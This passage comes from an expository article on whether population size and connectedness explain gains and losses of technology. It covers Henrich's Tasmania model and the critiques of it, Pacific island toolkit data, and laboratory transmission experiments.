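Skill therefore holds steady or improves only if *N* is at least exp(α/β − 0.577), where exp means about 2.72 raised to that power. This minimum depends on the ratio of α to β, so a skill that is hard to copy can still survive if learners' results vary enough. Each time the ratio rises by one, maintaining the skill requires about 2.72 times as many learners.

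| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

An island with 4,000 learners would therefore keep a skill with a ratio of 8 and slowly lose one with a ratio of 9. Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived, but only some of them would have been learning any given skill. Henrich excludes children, and also one sex because men and women did different work, which reduces *N* to about 1,000. Excluding older people too reduces it to 800. By his count, the island would lose both skills, but a skill with a ratio of 7 would keep improving. The model thus allows stone tools to improve while more difficult crafts are lost.

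Population size has a fairly weak effect because the model uses its logarithm. The rising sea eventually reduced Tasmania from about 115,000 to 67,800 square kilometres. Even if that halved the number of learners, it would lower the highest ratio of α to β the island could sustain by only 0.69. Losing many skills would require a much bigger fall in *N*, most of which would have to come from losing contact with the mainland. Henrich had no estimate of how many mainlanders the Tasmanians had been learning from, and he did not measure α and β for any real skill, though he hoped archaeologists would do so by experiment.

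Oddly, the formula also implies that a skill below the threshold declines by the same amount in every generation, without end. Henrich assumes that people eventually settle for a simpler technique with a lower ratio, such as a throwing club in place of a boomerang. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the formula.

### Was it sensible to stop?

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave these things up because they were better off without them. Harry Allen argued that people at that latitude who could eat seals and mutton-birds (a seabird) did well to give up fish. Ron Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre may protect people from the weather better than clothes do. Everett Bassett doubted that Tasmanians had ever fished. The fish bones at Rocky Cape match the sizes and kinds of fish in seals' stomachs, so people who butchered seals could have left them there. Henrich replies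 that the seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. He also thinks it would be just as puzzling if coastal people in a cool climate had never taken up fishing.

He answers the argument from climate mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Ona and Yahgan peoples lived about ten degrees further south than the Tasmanians, in incessant cold winds, and like them ate seals, birds and shellfish. They hunted with bows, harpoons and nets of seal hide, caught fish with baited lines, and wore sewn capes, leggings and moccasins. They used grease too, but often put it on their clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had substantial contact with larger groups to the north.

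The comparison makes it unlikely that a cold coast alone made all these tools useless. It is weaker evidence that the number of learners caused the difference, because two places so far apart differ in many other ways. Eating more seal and less fish, for example, could still have been the right choice for Tasmania.

The two explanations are also compatible. If everyone's fishing gear gets slightly worse with each generation, fishing will eventually not be worth the effort, and a sensible person will stop. Henrich accepts that people weigh costs and benefits, but denies that they know enough to get the answer right without copying others.

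Crafts can also die out by accident. In a group of ten adults, perhaps only two know how to make a certain trap, and neither happens to pass it on. Henrich doubts that such accidents explain the Tasmanian record, because the losses would not be concentrated among the most difficult skills, and because people could later reinvent what they had lost. Bone tools and fishing never came back in well over 3,000 years. In his model, people may reinvent a skill many times, but there are too few learners to sustain it, so it fades before it leaves any trace in the ground. That would explain why the lost skills never reappear in the record, but this part of the model is very hard to test, because an archaeologist could not tell a skill that people kept reinventing and losing from one that nobody reinvented.

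### The dispute over copying the best

Twelve years later, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, PNAS, 2016) criticized the model and its use of the archaeology. It first challenged the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Many studies of small-scale societies find that children learn mainly from their parents. In Vaesen's simulations, population size has no effect on skill if people learn only from a parent or copy whatever most people do. If they copy someone at random, population size matters only within a certain range.

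Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied in a letter, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. Several of them had produced models and experiments that supported the idea. They say that the same field studies show learning in two stages. Children first learn from a parent, and later switch to someone else if they see that person doing better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. Learners can also combine copying the successful with copying the majority. A young hunter might pick out the three best hunters and do what most of them do.

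The letter's appendix also notes that Henrich had considered learning from parents in 2004. He let a fraction *p* of learning come from the best person and the rest from parents, and found that the change per generation was *p* times what it was when all learning came from the best person. If so, even a little copying of the best person makes population size matter, and the number of learners needed to maintain a skill stays the same.

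But that result depends on the generous assumption that children who copy a parent end up, on average, as skilled as the parent. Only then is it correct to multiply the whole formula by *p*. If these children lose as much skill as other learners do, the long-run outcome depends roughly on the number of learners who copy the best, or *p* times *N*. With *p* at 0.2, a skill with a ratio of 8 would then need about 8,400 learners instead of 1,670. Losses on a small island would be more likely, but it would be harder to explain how people had kept such skills in the first place. The truth may lie in between, because a child can watch a parent for years and may copy a parent more accurately than they would copy a famous hunter in another band.

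Vaesen had been more favorable to Henrich's model in an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), which tried more cautious assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy, and concluded that the model largely held up. The paper also replaced the Gumbel curve with the ordinary bell curve, a change that Henrich and colleagues say reduces the effect only slightly.

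Another objection concerns what people do when their skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagine villagers who catch 100 fish a day with nets until a disease kills some of them. The survivors are less skilled and catch only 90. In Henrich's account, they would switch to something simpler, such as fishing with a hand line. But they could also practise more, trade for food, eat more of something else, or carry on as before because they have fewer people to feed. The point about practice is probably the strongest. It means α is partly under people's control, and a group that cared about a skill could spend more time teaching it.

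The two sides also disagree about what makes a technique complex. In Henrich's model, the vulnerable techniques are the ones that are hard to copy. Other researchers measure complexity by how many parts a tool has, or by how much those parts depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), which Vaesen co-wrote, used the second of these measures and found that population size mattered only under some conditions. Henrich and colleagues reply that it did matter in that model when everyone copied the best, so this disagreement also depends on whom people copy.

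### Were the lost skills the hard ones?

The archaeological objection is simpler and more damaging. If Henrich is right, the skills Tasmanians lost should have been harder than those they kept. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only kind of artefact we know Tasmanians stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and made some stone tools that took more skill than a bone point. They also mined and traded ochre, pierced shells for necklaces, and performed elaborate funerals.

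Henrich could say that bone points matter mainly as evidence that people made fitted clothes, and that people stopped producing the points once they no longer made the clothes. This would fit the model much better, because a warm, close-fitting garment is harder to copy than a sharpened bone. But archaeologists would then have to infer the main loss from the points, which people could have stopped using for other reasons.

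Fishing could be a better example of a difficult skill. The fish remains at Rocky Cape include about 30 species, which suggests that people used baited traps or tidal fish traps and not just spears. But this holds only if people caught the fish, and Bassett's explanation that the remains came from seals is still possible.

Researchers disagree even about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim alongside and pull through cold water. Unless researchers agree on how to rate the difficulty of such skills, each side can classify them to suit its argument.

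In their letter, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian archaeological evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on this one example. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't answer the objection about Tasmania.

A similar exchange took place a decade earlier, when the anthropologist Dwight Read criticised the model and Henrich responded. In his rejoinder, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read complained that Henrich had still not dealt with the basic problem that models of this type contradict the data on hunter-gatherers. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that Read's evidence included small populations that maintain highly complex technologies. Such cases would refute the claim that small groups always have simple tools, but they are weaker evidence against Henrich's version, in which a small group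 in frequent contact with its neighbours can draw on a large pool of learners.

### A short list of tools is not a poor life

Jones wrote that isolation had led to a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and his model predicts the loss of particular skills, not a general decline.

Comparisons that rank Tasmanians last still tend to mislead, because they mostly count equipment for getting food. Knowledge that people remember or perform together leaves no tools to count. George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among Tasmanians from 1829 to 1834, recorded their creation stories and ideas about the cosmos, and other accounts describe many songs and dances. Vaesen and colleagues argue that many of these songs and stories must have been harder to learn than making a bone point. An Australian Museum article describes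 woven bark windbreaks in the east of the island, conical huts in the northwest and southeast, bark tombs and rock carvings.

Tasmanian women also dived in cold water for crustaceans, which took strength and a lot of practice but hardly any equipment. Henrich knows of no other foragers in a cold climate who did this, and thinks the practice may have developed because people lacked more complex ways of getting food.

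The written record may also omit things that people could do. A later review of the evidence by Beth Gott cast serious doubt on some writers' belief that Tasmanians had no way of making fire. Robinson's journals may understate what people used to make, because he wrote them after British colonists had been on the island for over 25 years and had badly disrupted Aboriginal life. Omissions by writers can't explain the missing bone tools, however, which disappeared from the archaeological record thousands of years earlier.

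### Could have happened, or did happen?

The claim that population size *can* affect which skills survive is fairly well supported. It follows from the model whenever copies are usually worse than the original and at least some learners seek out the best demonstrators. Models with quite different assumptions give similar results. In *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017), separate populations invent things independently and occasional migrants combine them, and small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects. Henrich also cites some Pacific islands where people seem to have lost the ability to build seagoing canoes despite having the wood and an obvious need for boats, but he admits that the evidence is too thin to favor any one explanation. Experimental results are mixed. Some experiments have reproduced a "Tasmanian effect" in the laboratory, while *Increasing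 population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite. Comparisons across many societies are also mixed, and *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the hypothesis.

For population size to explain the Tasmanian record, the number of learners must have fallen far enough, the skills that disappeared must have been harder to copy than those that survived, and the losses must have come at about the right speed. There is little direct evidence for the first condition, and the second is seriously disputed.

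The decline in the model is also too fast. With 1,000 learners and a ratio of 8, average skill falls by 0.52β per generation, and the best maker is 6.9β above average. After about 13 generations, or a little over 300 years, the best maker would be no better than the average one had been at the start. But Tasmanians were still making bone tools at least 6,500 years after the sea cut them off. The model can produce a decline that slow if the ratio is very close to the threshold, or if *N* shrank gradually as the sea went on rising, but nobody would have predicted that from the model.

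The Tiwi, a second isolated population, offer some support. They live on two islands 50 kilometres off the north coast of Australia, and they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging societies. Henrich puts their number at about 5,500 when Europeans arrived. *Indigenous Australian genomes show deep structure and rich novel variation* (2023) reports an effective population of about 1,500 and describes this as consistent with historical surveys. The lower number would fit Henrich's argument better. But the Tiwi live in the tropics, where foragers tend to have simpler equipment anyway, and a simple toolkit does not show that they once had a more complex one.

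The most useful new evidence might come from the experiments Henrich hoped for, in which beginners would learn from experts how to make a bone point, a fitted skin cloak and a Tasmanian bark canoe. Researchers could measure how far the beginners' results fall short (α) and how much they vary (β). If cloaks had a much higher ratio of α to β than canoes, the model would explain well why Tasmanians kept canoes but lost cloaks. If canoes had the higher ratio, it would be hard to see how a shortage of learners could have led to the loss of cloaks.

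## Population and toolkits on Pacific islands and elsewhere

Tasmania is a single case, and the gap between Tasmanians and mainlanders depends on how one counts. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, trace the claim that mainlanders had hundreds of extra tools to a rough guess by Rhys Jones, who had added up the tools of several peoples. Researchers have systematically counted food-getting tools for only five Aboriginal peoples, who had between 11 and 16 types each. The Tasmanians had 11. Collard and colleagues see no big difference in the number of types, but the number of parts differs greatly. The Tasmanians' tools had 15 parts in all, compared with 42 for the Arrernte and 63 for the Pitapita, both on the mainland. A general test of the population claim needs similar counts for many societies of different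 sizes.

### Ten island societies

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Two earlier tests had found no effect of population size, but both studied peoples on continents and lacked data on their contact with neighbouring groups. The sea makes the boundaries between island populations clearer. Islands also vary greatly in size, so the number of people they support differs for reasons largely unrelated to their fishing tools.

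Kline and Boyd counted each society's types of tool and the parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. They also classed each society's contact with others as high or low. StatisticalRethinkingJulia's *Oceanic tool complexity*, a statistics tutorial, reproduces the data:

| Society | People | Contact | Types of tool | Average parts per tool |
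|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 | 6.6 |

Larger societies generally had more tools, and tools with more parts. A power law is a simple way to describe the first relation, in which the number of tools equals *c* × *N*^*b*, where *N* is the population and *c* is a constant. If the exponent *b* were 1, doubling the population would double the number of tools, while if it were 0, population would make no difference. For these ten societies, the best fit is a *b* of about 0.27, so a society with ten times as many people would have about 1.9 times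 as many tools.

Malekula and Santa Cruz both had little contact with other islands, but Santa Cruz had 3.3 times as many people. The power law therefore predicts that Santa Cruz had about 1.4 (3.3^0.27) times as many tools as Malekula, or 18 tools. It actually had 24. Tikopia had 22 with only 400 more people than Malekula, so tool counts vary a lot around the general trend.

With so few societies, the estimate is rough. The 95% range for *b* runs from about 0.11 to 0.43, so ten times as many people could go with anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7 times as many tools. Leaving out Hawaii, which had almost 16 times as many people as Tonga, the next largest society, raises *b* to 0.34, but the range then stretches almost down to zero. Kline and Boyd also checked whether ethnographers had recorded more tools in the societies they studied most, and the effect of population remained.

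If contact gives people more demonstrators to learn from, it should have the same effect as a larger population. Yap had a third more people than Santa Cruz, so the power law predicts about two more tools. Yap had 19 more, and it also had high contact. Overall, four of the five high-contact societies had more tools than the power law predicts, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. A split this strong would happen by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence for an effect of contact is weaker than the evidence for an effect of population.

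The ten societies are also not fully independent. Many Pacific islanders descend from related voyagers who brought tools with them, and neighbours copy one another. If two islands have the same fish trap because both inherited it from the same ancestors, counting it twice exaggerates the evidence. Reanalyses have dealt with some of these problems. *Poisson Regression* follows the anthropologist Richard McElreath in treating the tools as counts, with cautious starting assumptions that keep ten data points from producing extreme estimates. The model in *Geographic Correlation and Oceanic Tools* allows nearby islands to resemble each other for reasons other than population. But distance is an imperfect stand-in for ancestry, since Tonga and Hawaii are both Polynesian despite being thousands of kilometres apart.

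A good fit to a power law doesn't show why larger societies have more tools, either. *Break your toys and glue them back together* fits Henrich's formula directly to the same islands, so that an island's technical skill depends on both its population size and how long people have lived there. Better evidence about the mechanism comes from Tonga, where the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women learning a new weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that the women's skills followed the lopsided curve Henrich had assumed, and that Bell's estimates suggested learners could easily lose such a skill if their teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and people began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

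### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of going hungry

The islanders in Kline and Boyd's study were farmers who also fished. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly supported a different explanation, the archaeologist Robin Torrence's risk hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people make more specialised tools where they are more likely to run out of food, and specialised tools tend to have more parts. Someone who can dig up roots all year may manage with a stick, but a seal hunter in an Arctic winter needs a harpoon with a detachable head.

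Collard and colleagues list eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation for toolkit differences. Only two supported the population explanation, and both were of farmers or herders. *Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013), the largest of the other six, compared 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America. It found that the number of items and techniques a group had was related to environmental risk but not to population. In a sample of 49 hunter-gatherer groups from several continents, population was related to some measures of the toolkit, but not after the researchers allowed for risk and how much people moved around. In Texas, the number of stone point types over more than 12,000 years varied with global temperature but not with population.

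A study of the central Californian coast tested the idea of lost skills more directly. Between about 950 and 700 years ago, people there switched from nets to hooks and lines, although nets bring in more food per hour. Brian Codding and Terry Jones argued that the switch did not fit a loss of net-fishing skill caused by the fall in population density. Such a loss should have led people slowly back to gear they already had, but the change was quick and the hooks were new. Net fishing takes a team, so it may have stopped being worth the effort.

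Read disputes Henrich's model by citing small populations with complex tools, including Inuit groups of a few hundred people. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), he also argues that even the Pacific data do not support it.

Among farmers and herders, the pattern is reversed. *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* covers 45 groups, and none of its measures of risk predicted their toolkits. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population accounted for 27% of the variation among 40 groups in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts, while risk again predicted neither. Collard led both studies, so his objection to population as an explanation is limited to the tools of hunter-gatherers.

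### Who belongs to the population?

Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the studies of hunter-gatherers counted the people in each group, while the theory is about the number of people who share know-how. The two numbers are the same only if the group is isolated. The 85 western groups include nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups. Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and held yearly rituals with one another. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare the studies to counting the kinds of tools in different American cities and finding that big cities have no more kinds than small ones.

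Henrich and colleagues also doubt the census figures. Nearly all the negative studies of living hunter-gatherers took their population figures from one book by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared his figures for 15 Californian groups with those in an earlier review that had kept only well-founded estimates, and only one agreed. Binford gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, while the review gives 3,900. If the exponent for hunter-gatherers is anything like the 0.27 on the Pacific islands, errors this large could easily hide the effect of population. Several of the negative studies also use the same or very similar data, so their results are not independent.

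Collard and colleagues give two answers. The first is that the figures for farmers, which do show an effect, came from similar methods. This isn't convincing, because the farming samples consist of larger and more distinct groups, many of them on islands. The second answer is better. Hunter-gatherers tend to have more complex tools in places that produce less food. Better figures would support the population hypothesis only if these places had more people than the productive ones, and in fact they have fewer. Still, people in poor places may travel further and know more people from other groups, so a region with few inhabitants could have a large pool of learners, though this would need to be measured.

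There is some evidence that these groups did learn from one another. Peter Jordan and Stephen Shennan studied many of the same western groups and found that neighbours had more similar technology even after allowing for their surroundings. (Techniques likewise followed the links between chimpanzee communities.)

Even very rare contact between groups might upset the comparison between population and toolkit size. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, simulated groups that invent, lose and exchange tools. An isolated group of 200 people ended up with about 40 tools. With a neighbour of 400 people, it had about 135, although someone arrived from the neighbour at most once in 500 time steps. An isolated group would need about 370 people to keep that many. The neighbour lacked about 55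 of the 135 tools, so two groups can have quite different toolkits and still owe much to each other.

The real effect of contact is probably smaller than in the main simulations, where each migrant brings every tool their own group has. In these simulations, the number of tools in an isolated group also rises with the square of its population, a far steeper increase than any found on the Pacific islands.

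The reply about contact is a problem for the collective brain account too, because if researchers can attribute any negative result to unrecorded contact, no comparison of toolkits can count against it. To test the account, they would need to measure contact first and then predict which groups should have more tools.

### Do more people make better tools, or the reverse?

Better tools also feed more people, so a correlation between population and tools doesn't show which caused the other. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) calculated how quickly a population can grow to the limit its land can feed. Suppose it grows by 1% a year when there is plenty of room. If it starts at 1% of the limit, it will reach 99% in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the limit, the population will reach 99% of the new one in about 460 more years. Major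 inventions usually came much further apart than this, so for most of history population had time to catch up with technology.

Richerson and colleagues think population and cultural complexity affect each other. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues instead that complex culture leads to dense populations, not the reverse.

This is less of a worry for the Pacific islands than for most places. The islanders also farmed, so fishing gear provided only part of their food, and the size of an island limits its population whatever tools people have. Language provides another check, because a larger vocabulary doesn't increase the food supply. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster.

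If better tools always led to more people, hunter-gatherers with complex tools should have larger populations. The negative studies therefore also count against this explanation. It could still be true if people in harsh places need complex tools just to keep a small population alive.

### The Upper Palaeolithic

Some archaeologists have used population to explain a much larger change. The Upper Palaeolithic, which began in Europe about 45,000 years ago, brought together art, projectile weapons and other things that archaeologists associate with modern human behaviour. Much of this had appeared earlier in Africa. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that these things appeared together when enough people lived close enough to each other to maintain them. They extended Henrich's model to many groups linked by migration, and found that more migration had the same effect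 as a larger population.

To test this, they used DNA to estimate Europe's population density at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, took that as the threshold, and estimated when other regions had reached it. According to Collard and colleagues, the dates fitted the archaeology in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but were far off in southern, northern and central Asia. The package also disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa between about 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, although density there had not fallen below the threshold. Later estimates from whole genomes fit even less well, suggesting that African populations were shrinking when the package first appeared there and that Europe's population was at a historic low when it arrived.

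Powell, Shennan and Thomas, who helped write Henrich's reply, say these genetic estimates of population size also depend on how much groups mix. When separate groups start to mix, the estimated population falls, even though each person can now learn from more people. An apparent population low could therefore be a good time for culture. They add that they relied only on regions with evidence of mixing, which did not include the parts of Asia where the dates were wrong. The defence is reasonable, but it also makes the successful matches less impressive, since they depend on the same kind of estimate.

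The size of gathered shellfish gives a rough measure of population that doesn't depend on DNA. When more people gather shellfish, fewer shellfish live long enough to grow large. In South Africa, shellfish size did not change until the Later Stone Age, well after the first signs of more complex behaviour. Local population growth is therefore an unlikely cause of that behaviour, but shell size can't be used to tell whether people had more contact with other groups.

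### Where population has mattered

The two studies that found a link between population size and toolkits cover farmers and herders, in groups that are mostly distinct from their neighbours and vary widely in size. Kline and Boyd's islands had between 1,100 and 275,000 people, and Collard's 40 groups ranged from a few thousand people to tens of millions. The hunter-gatherer groups mostly had a few hundred or a few thousand people, and many were in close contact. Because the two kinds of groups differ in all these ways at once, we can't yet tell whether farming itself matters or whether the effect is just easier to see in large, separate populations.

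Large farming societies can also support specialists, and when they do, the number of people in a craft may matter more than the total population. Henrich and colleagues describe potters in the ancient Levant who used a wheel to shape coils of clay. In the fifth and third millennia BCE, only a few potters used this technique, and they worked solely for the elite. Both times, the technique disappeared when the elite fell, although it was more efficient than working by hand. It did not last until enough potters were using it.

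## Laboratory groups: how size and connection affect what accumulates

Comparisons of real societies can't isolate the effect of population, but in a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same task and vary only how many people each learner can copy, or who can learn from whom. Many of these experiments use chains of short "generations", as the wheel experiment did.

### Experiments in which more people helped

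In 2013 Maxime Derex and his colleagues in Montpellier tested 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a short video on how to make a simple arrowhead or a complex fishing net, then played 15 rounds of a computer game that involved drawing these tools. Players learned how well the others had done and could copy one person's design. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, report that arrowheads improved and nets kept their quality only in the groups of 8 and 16.

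Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The dispute centred on how many groups had stopped making nets by the end. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a lone player would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads in the last round. If players chose independently, 64% of pairs would have no one making nets, compared with only 3% of groups of 16. The real groups came close to these figures. Players in larger groups were also somewhat more likely to make nets, but not significantly so. The larger groups may therefore have kept the net simply because they had more people who might make one. Derex counts this as support for an effect of group size, since he expects numbers alone to be the main reason size matters. That is reasonable as an account of whether a skill survives, but it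 doesn't show that a larger group makes anyone better at it.

Muthukrishna's team (2014) gave learners either one demonstrator or five. In one experiment, people used complicated image-editing software to draw a symbol, with help from the previous generation. People in the chains with five demonstrators wrote increasingly effective instructions, and their symbols improved more than those in the chains with one. Another experiment imitated the supposed loss of skills in Tasmania by starting with people trained to tie a difficult knot. The skill survived better with five demonstrators. Learners could study all five, but mostly copied whoever had done best.

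In Kempe and Mesoudi's own experiment, 80 students in ten chains of four generations worked on a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle without a picture to guide them. Each had 12 minutes and started from scratch, but could look at unfinished puzzles from the previous generation. Students in five chains saw one such puzzle, and students in the other five saw three. The number of pieces joined rose over the generations only among those who saw three. With so few chains, the size of the benefit is uncertain. It also has a different source from the benefit in Henrich's model, because students didn't have to work out who was best. They could use all three puzzles, which together usually show more of the picture than one.

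### Paper planes

Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, asked 300 people in Scotland to make a paper plane that would fly as far as possible. Each person had five minutes to watch others and five minutes to build. The participants formed 30 chains of ten people, with one demonstrator to watch in ten of the chains, two in another ten and three in the rest. Planes flew further over the generations in chains with one or two demonstrators, but did not improve significantly in chains with three. However, the overall differences between these conditions were too small to show that having three demonstrators was worse.

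Caldwell and Millen suspect the timetable caused this result. They wanted everyone to have the same building time, so with three demonstrators, a new person had to replace an old one every minute and 40 seconds. A learner who had watched the most experienced builder might lose sight of the finished plane soon after starting to fold.

In a later experiment, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Nicolas Fay, Caldwell and others gave learners 90 seconds with each plane, however many there were. Most of the 543 students, all in Western Australia, worked in chains of eight generations with one, two or four demonstrators. Between the first generation and the last, the average flight distance grew by 1.21 metres with one demonstrator. It grew by 0.22 metres with two and shrank by 0.23 metres with four, but neither of these two changes was significant. However, the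 larger groups had from the start better planes to copy.

Fay's team think that too many planes overloaded people's working memory, which holds about four pieces of information at a time. A single plane takes up three: its shape, how far it flew and how to fold it. As evidence, they report that learners' planes resembled the demonstrators' planes less when there were more demonstrators. But the team rated 1,449 pairs of planes, the number that results from comparing every plane with all the planes its maker had seen. This makes the evidence weaker than it looks, because a learner who copied one of four planes perfectly and ignored the rest would still have a low average resemblance.

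### Why the results differ

A learner with many demonstrators can copy the best one or combine what several of them know. Knowledge from several people is easy to combine when solving a jigsaw puzzle, but not when making nets or tying knots. In the net and knot experiments, though, learners could find out who had done best and give that person most of their attention.

Both approaches were difficult in Fay's experiment. Mixing two good plane designs often produces a bad plane. Learners saw how far each plane had flown, but they had to study every plane for the same time, in random order. The experimenters took each plane away before showing the next, so someone who realised at the end that the first plane was the best could not go back to it.

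Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, therefore deny that the result counts against Henrich's model, which assumes that people choose whom to learn from. They count five experiments in which larger groups did better and two in which they did not. But they say most of the favourable experiments are poor tests of the model, because learners could combine ideas from several people, a process the model does not include.

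Paper planes may also be too easy to make. In Henrich's formula, a chain with one learner per generation can improve only if learners on average do better than the person they copy, and the single chains did improve. Population size should matter most for skills that nearly everyone copies badly. Still, under the formula, extra demonstrators should speed up progress even on an easy skill, so the ease of the task can't be the whole explanation.

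Some experiments on made-up communication systems support the idea that watching many people at once is the problem. According to Fay's team, members of larger groups dealt with one partner at a time, and the systems they developed were more effective and easier to learn than those of smaller groups. People may benefit from a large population as long as they don't have to watch everyone at once.

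### Six people, two kinds of network

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size at six and varied the connections between members instead. Their 144 students played a game about making a remedy for a virus. Players began with six ingredients and could mix any three, including repeats, which gives 56 mixtures. Every mixture had a score, and two of them also unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures containing A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those containing B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To get further, a player had to use A3 and B3 in the same mixture.

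In the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 trials. Each of the 12 partly connected groups began as three separate pairs. After 36 trials, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials and then returned to their partners, so each pair could learn what the others had found.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
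|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0% | 58% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the connections made no difference, a gap as large as seven groups to none would occur in only about one in 200 such experiments.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first because a good discovery reached all six players immediately. But it also led them all to work on the same line of remedies. The best mixture of starting ingredients scored 48 points, whereas a mixture containing A1 earned a bonus of about 43 points on top of the points for its ingredients. Anyone who had A1 would therefore lose points by going back to look for B1. On average, these groups made their best remedy after 35 trials and did not improve on it in the second half of the game.

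Players in pairs were just as keen to copy success, but they could see only one other person, so different pairs often took different paths. In three of the 12 groups, however, all three pairs took the same path, which matches the quarter expected if each pair is equally likely to take either one. In two others, the pairs started on different paths, but everybody switched to the one that was ahead after players learned of it from a visit.

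Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress would eventually depend on joining two paths. Their result therefore shows that too much connection can do harm in such cases, but not how common such cases are. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that better-connected groups did better, even on a problem with many tempting but inferior solutions. Its participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time, so a group stuck on a poor spot could still find a good one by chance. Derex and Boyd reply that real inventions build on earlier ones. A wheelbarrow, for example, combines a lever with a wheel, so nobody can invent one without having both. The history of invention is better evidence on this point than either game.

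### The Agta networks

Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, asked whether hunter-gatherers have the useful, partly connected kind of network. They studied 53 Agta adults in seven forest camps and 37 in three coastal camps in the Philippines. For a month, everyone wore a wireless device that recorded each hour who was within three metres.

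The researchers then simulated a version of the remedy game with one player for each person. In each round, two players mixed three medicinal plants, and people who spent more time together in real life were more likely to be paired. The table shows the average number of rounds, over 1,000 runs, needed to find a drug that joined the two paths.

| Who learns of a discovery | Forest camps | Coastal camps |
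|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 510 | 699 |
| Everyone the two finders had met | 177 | 517 |
| Only the finders' close kin | 61 | 99 |

The real network saved much more time in the forest, where 35% of all possible pairs had met during the month, than on the coast, where 69% had. We would expect this if sparse connections help. Migliano and colleagues cite evidence that hunter-gatherers pass on knowledge of medicinal plants mainly within families, so the last row is less artificial than it may seem. The BaYaka, foragers in Central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, but nobody in one sample knew them all.

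However, the simulation leaves out the main disadvantage of keeping knowledge within families, which is that a remedy known to only one family can disappear with it. In the simulation, players learn every discovery perfectly and nobody dies. Derex and Mesoudi point out that restricting the flow of ideas is bound to look beneficial when knowledge can't be lost.

Migliano's simulation is also in some tension with the earlier experiment. Derex and Boyd thought that camps within one language group probably mix too much to develop radically different techniques, so they expected the benefit to come from contact between peoples with different languages. In the simulation, the benefit arises among families and camps a few kilometres apart. Such close neighbours can keep separate traditions only if they invent things faster than they share them. It is easy to set up a game this way, but researchers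 know little about how fast real foragers invent and lose techniques.

### Spreading good ideas and keeping variety

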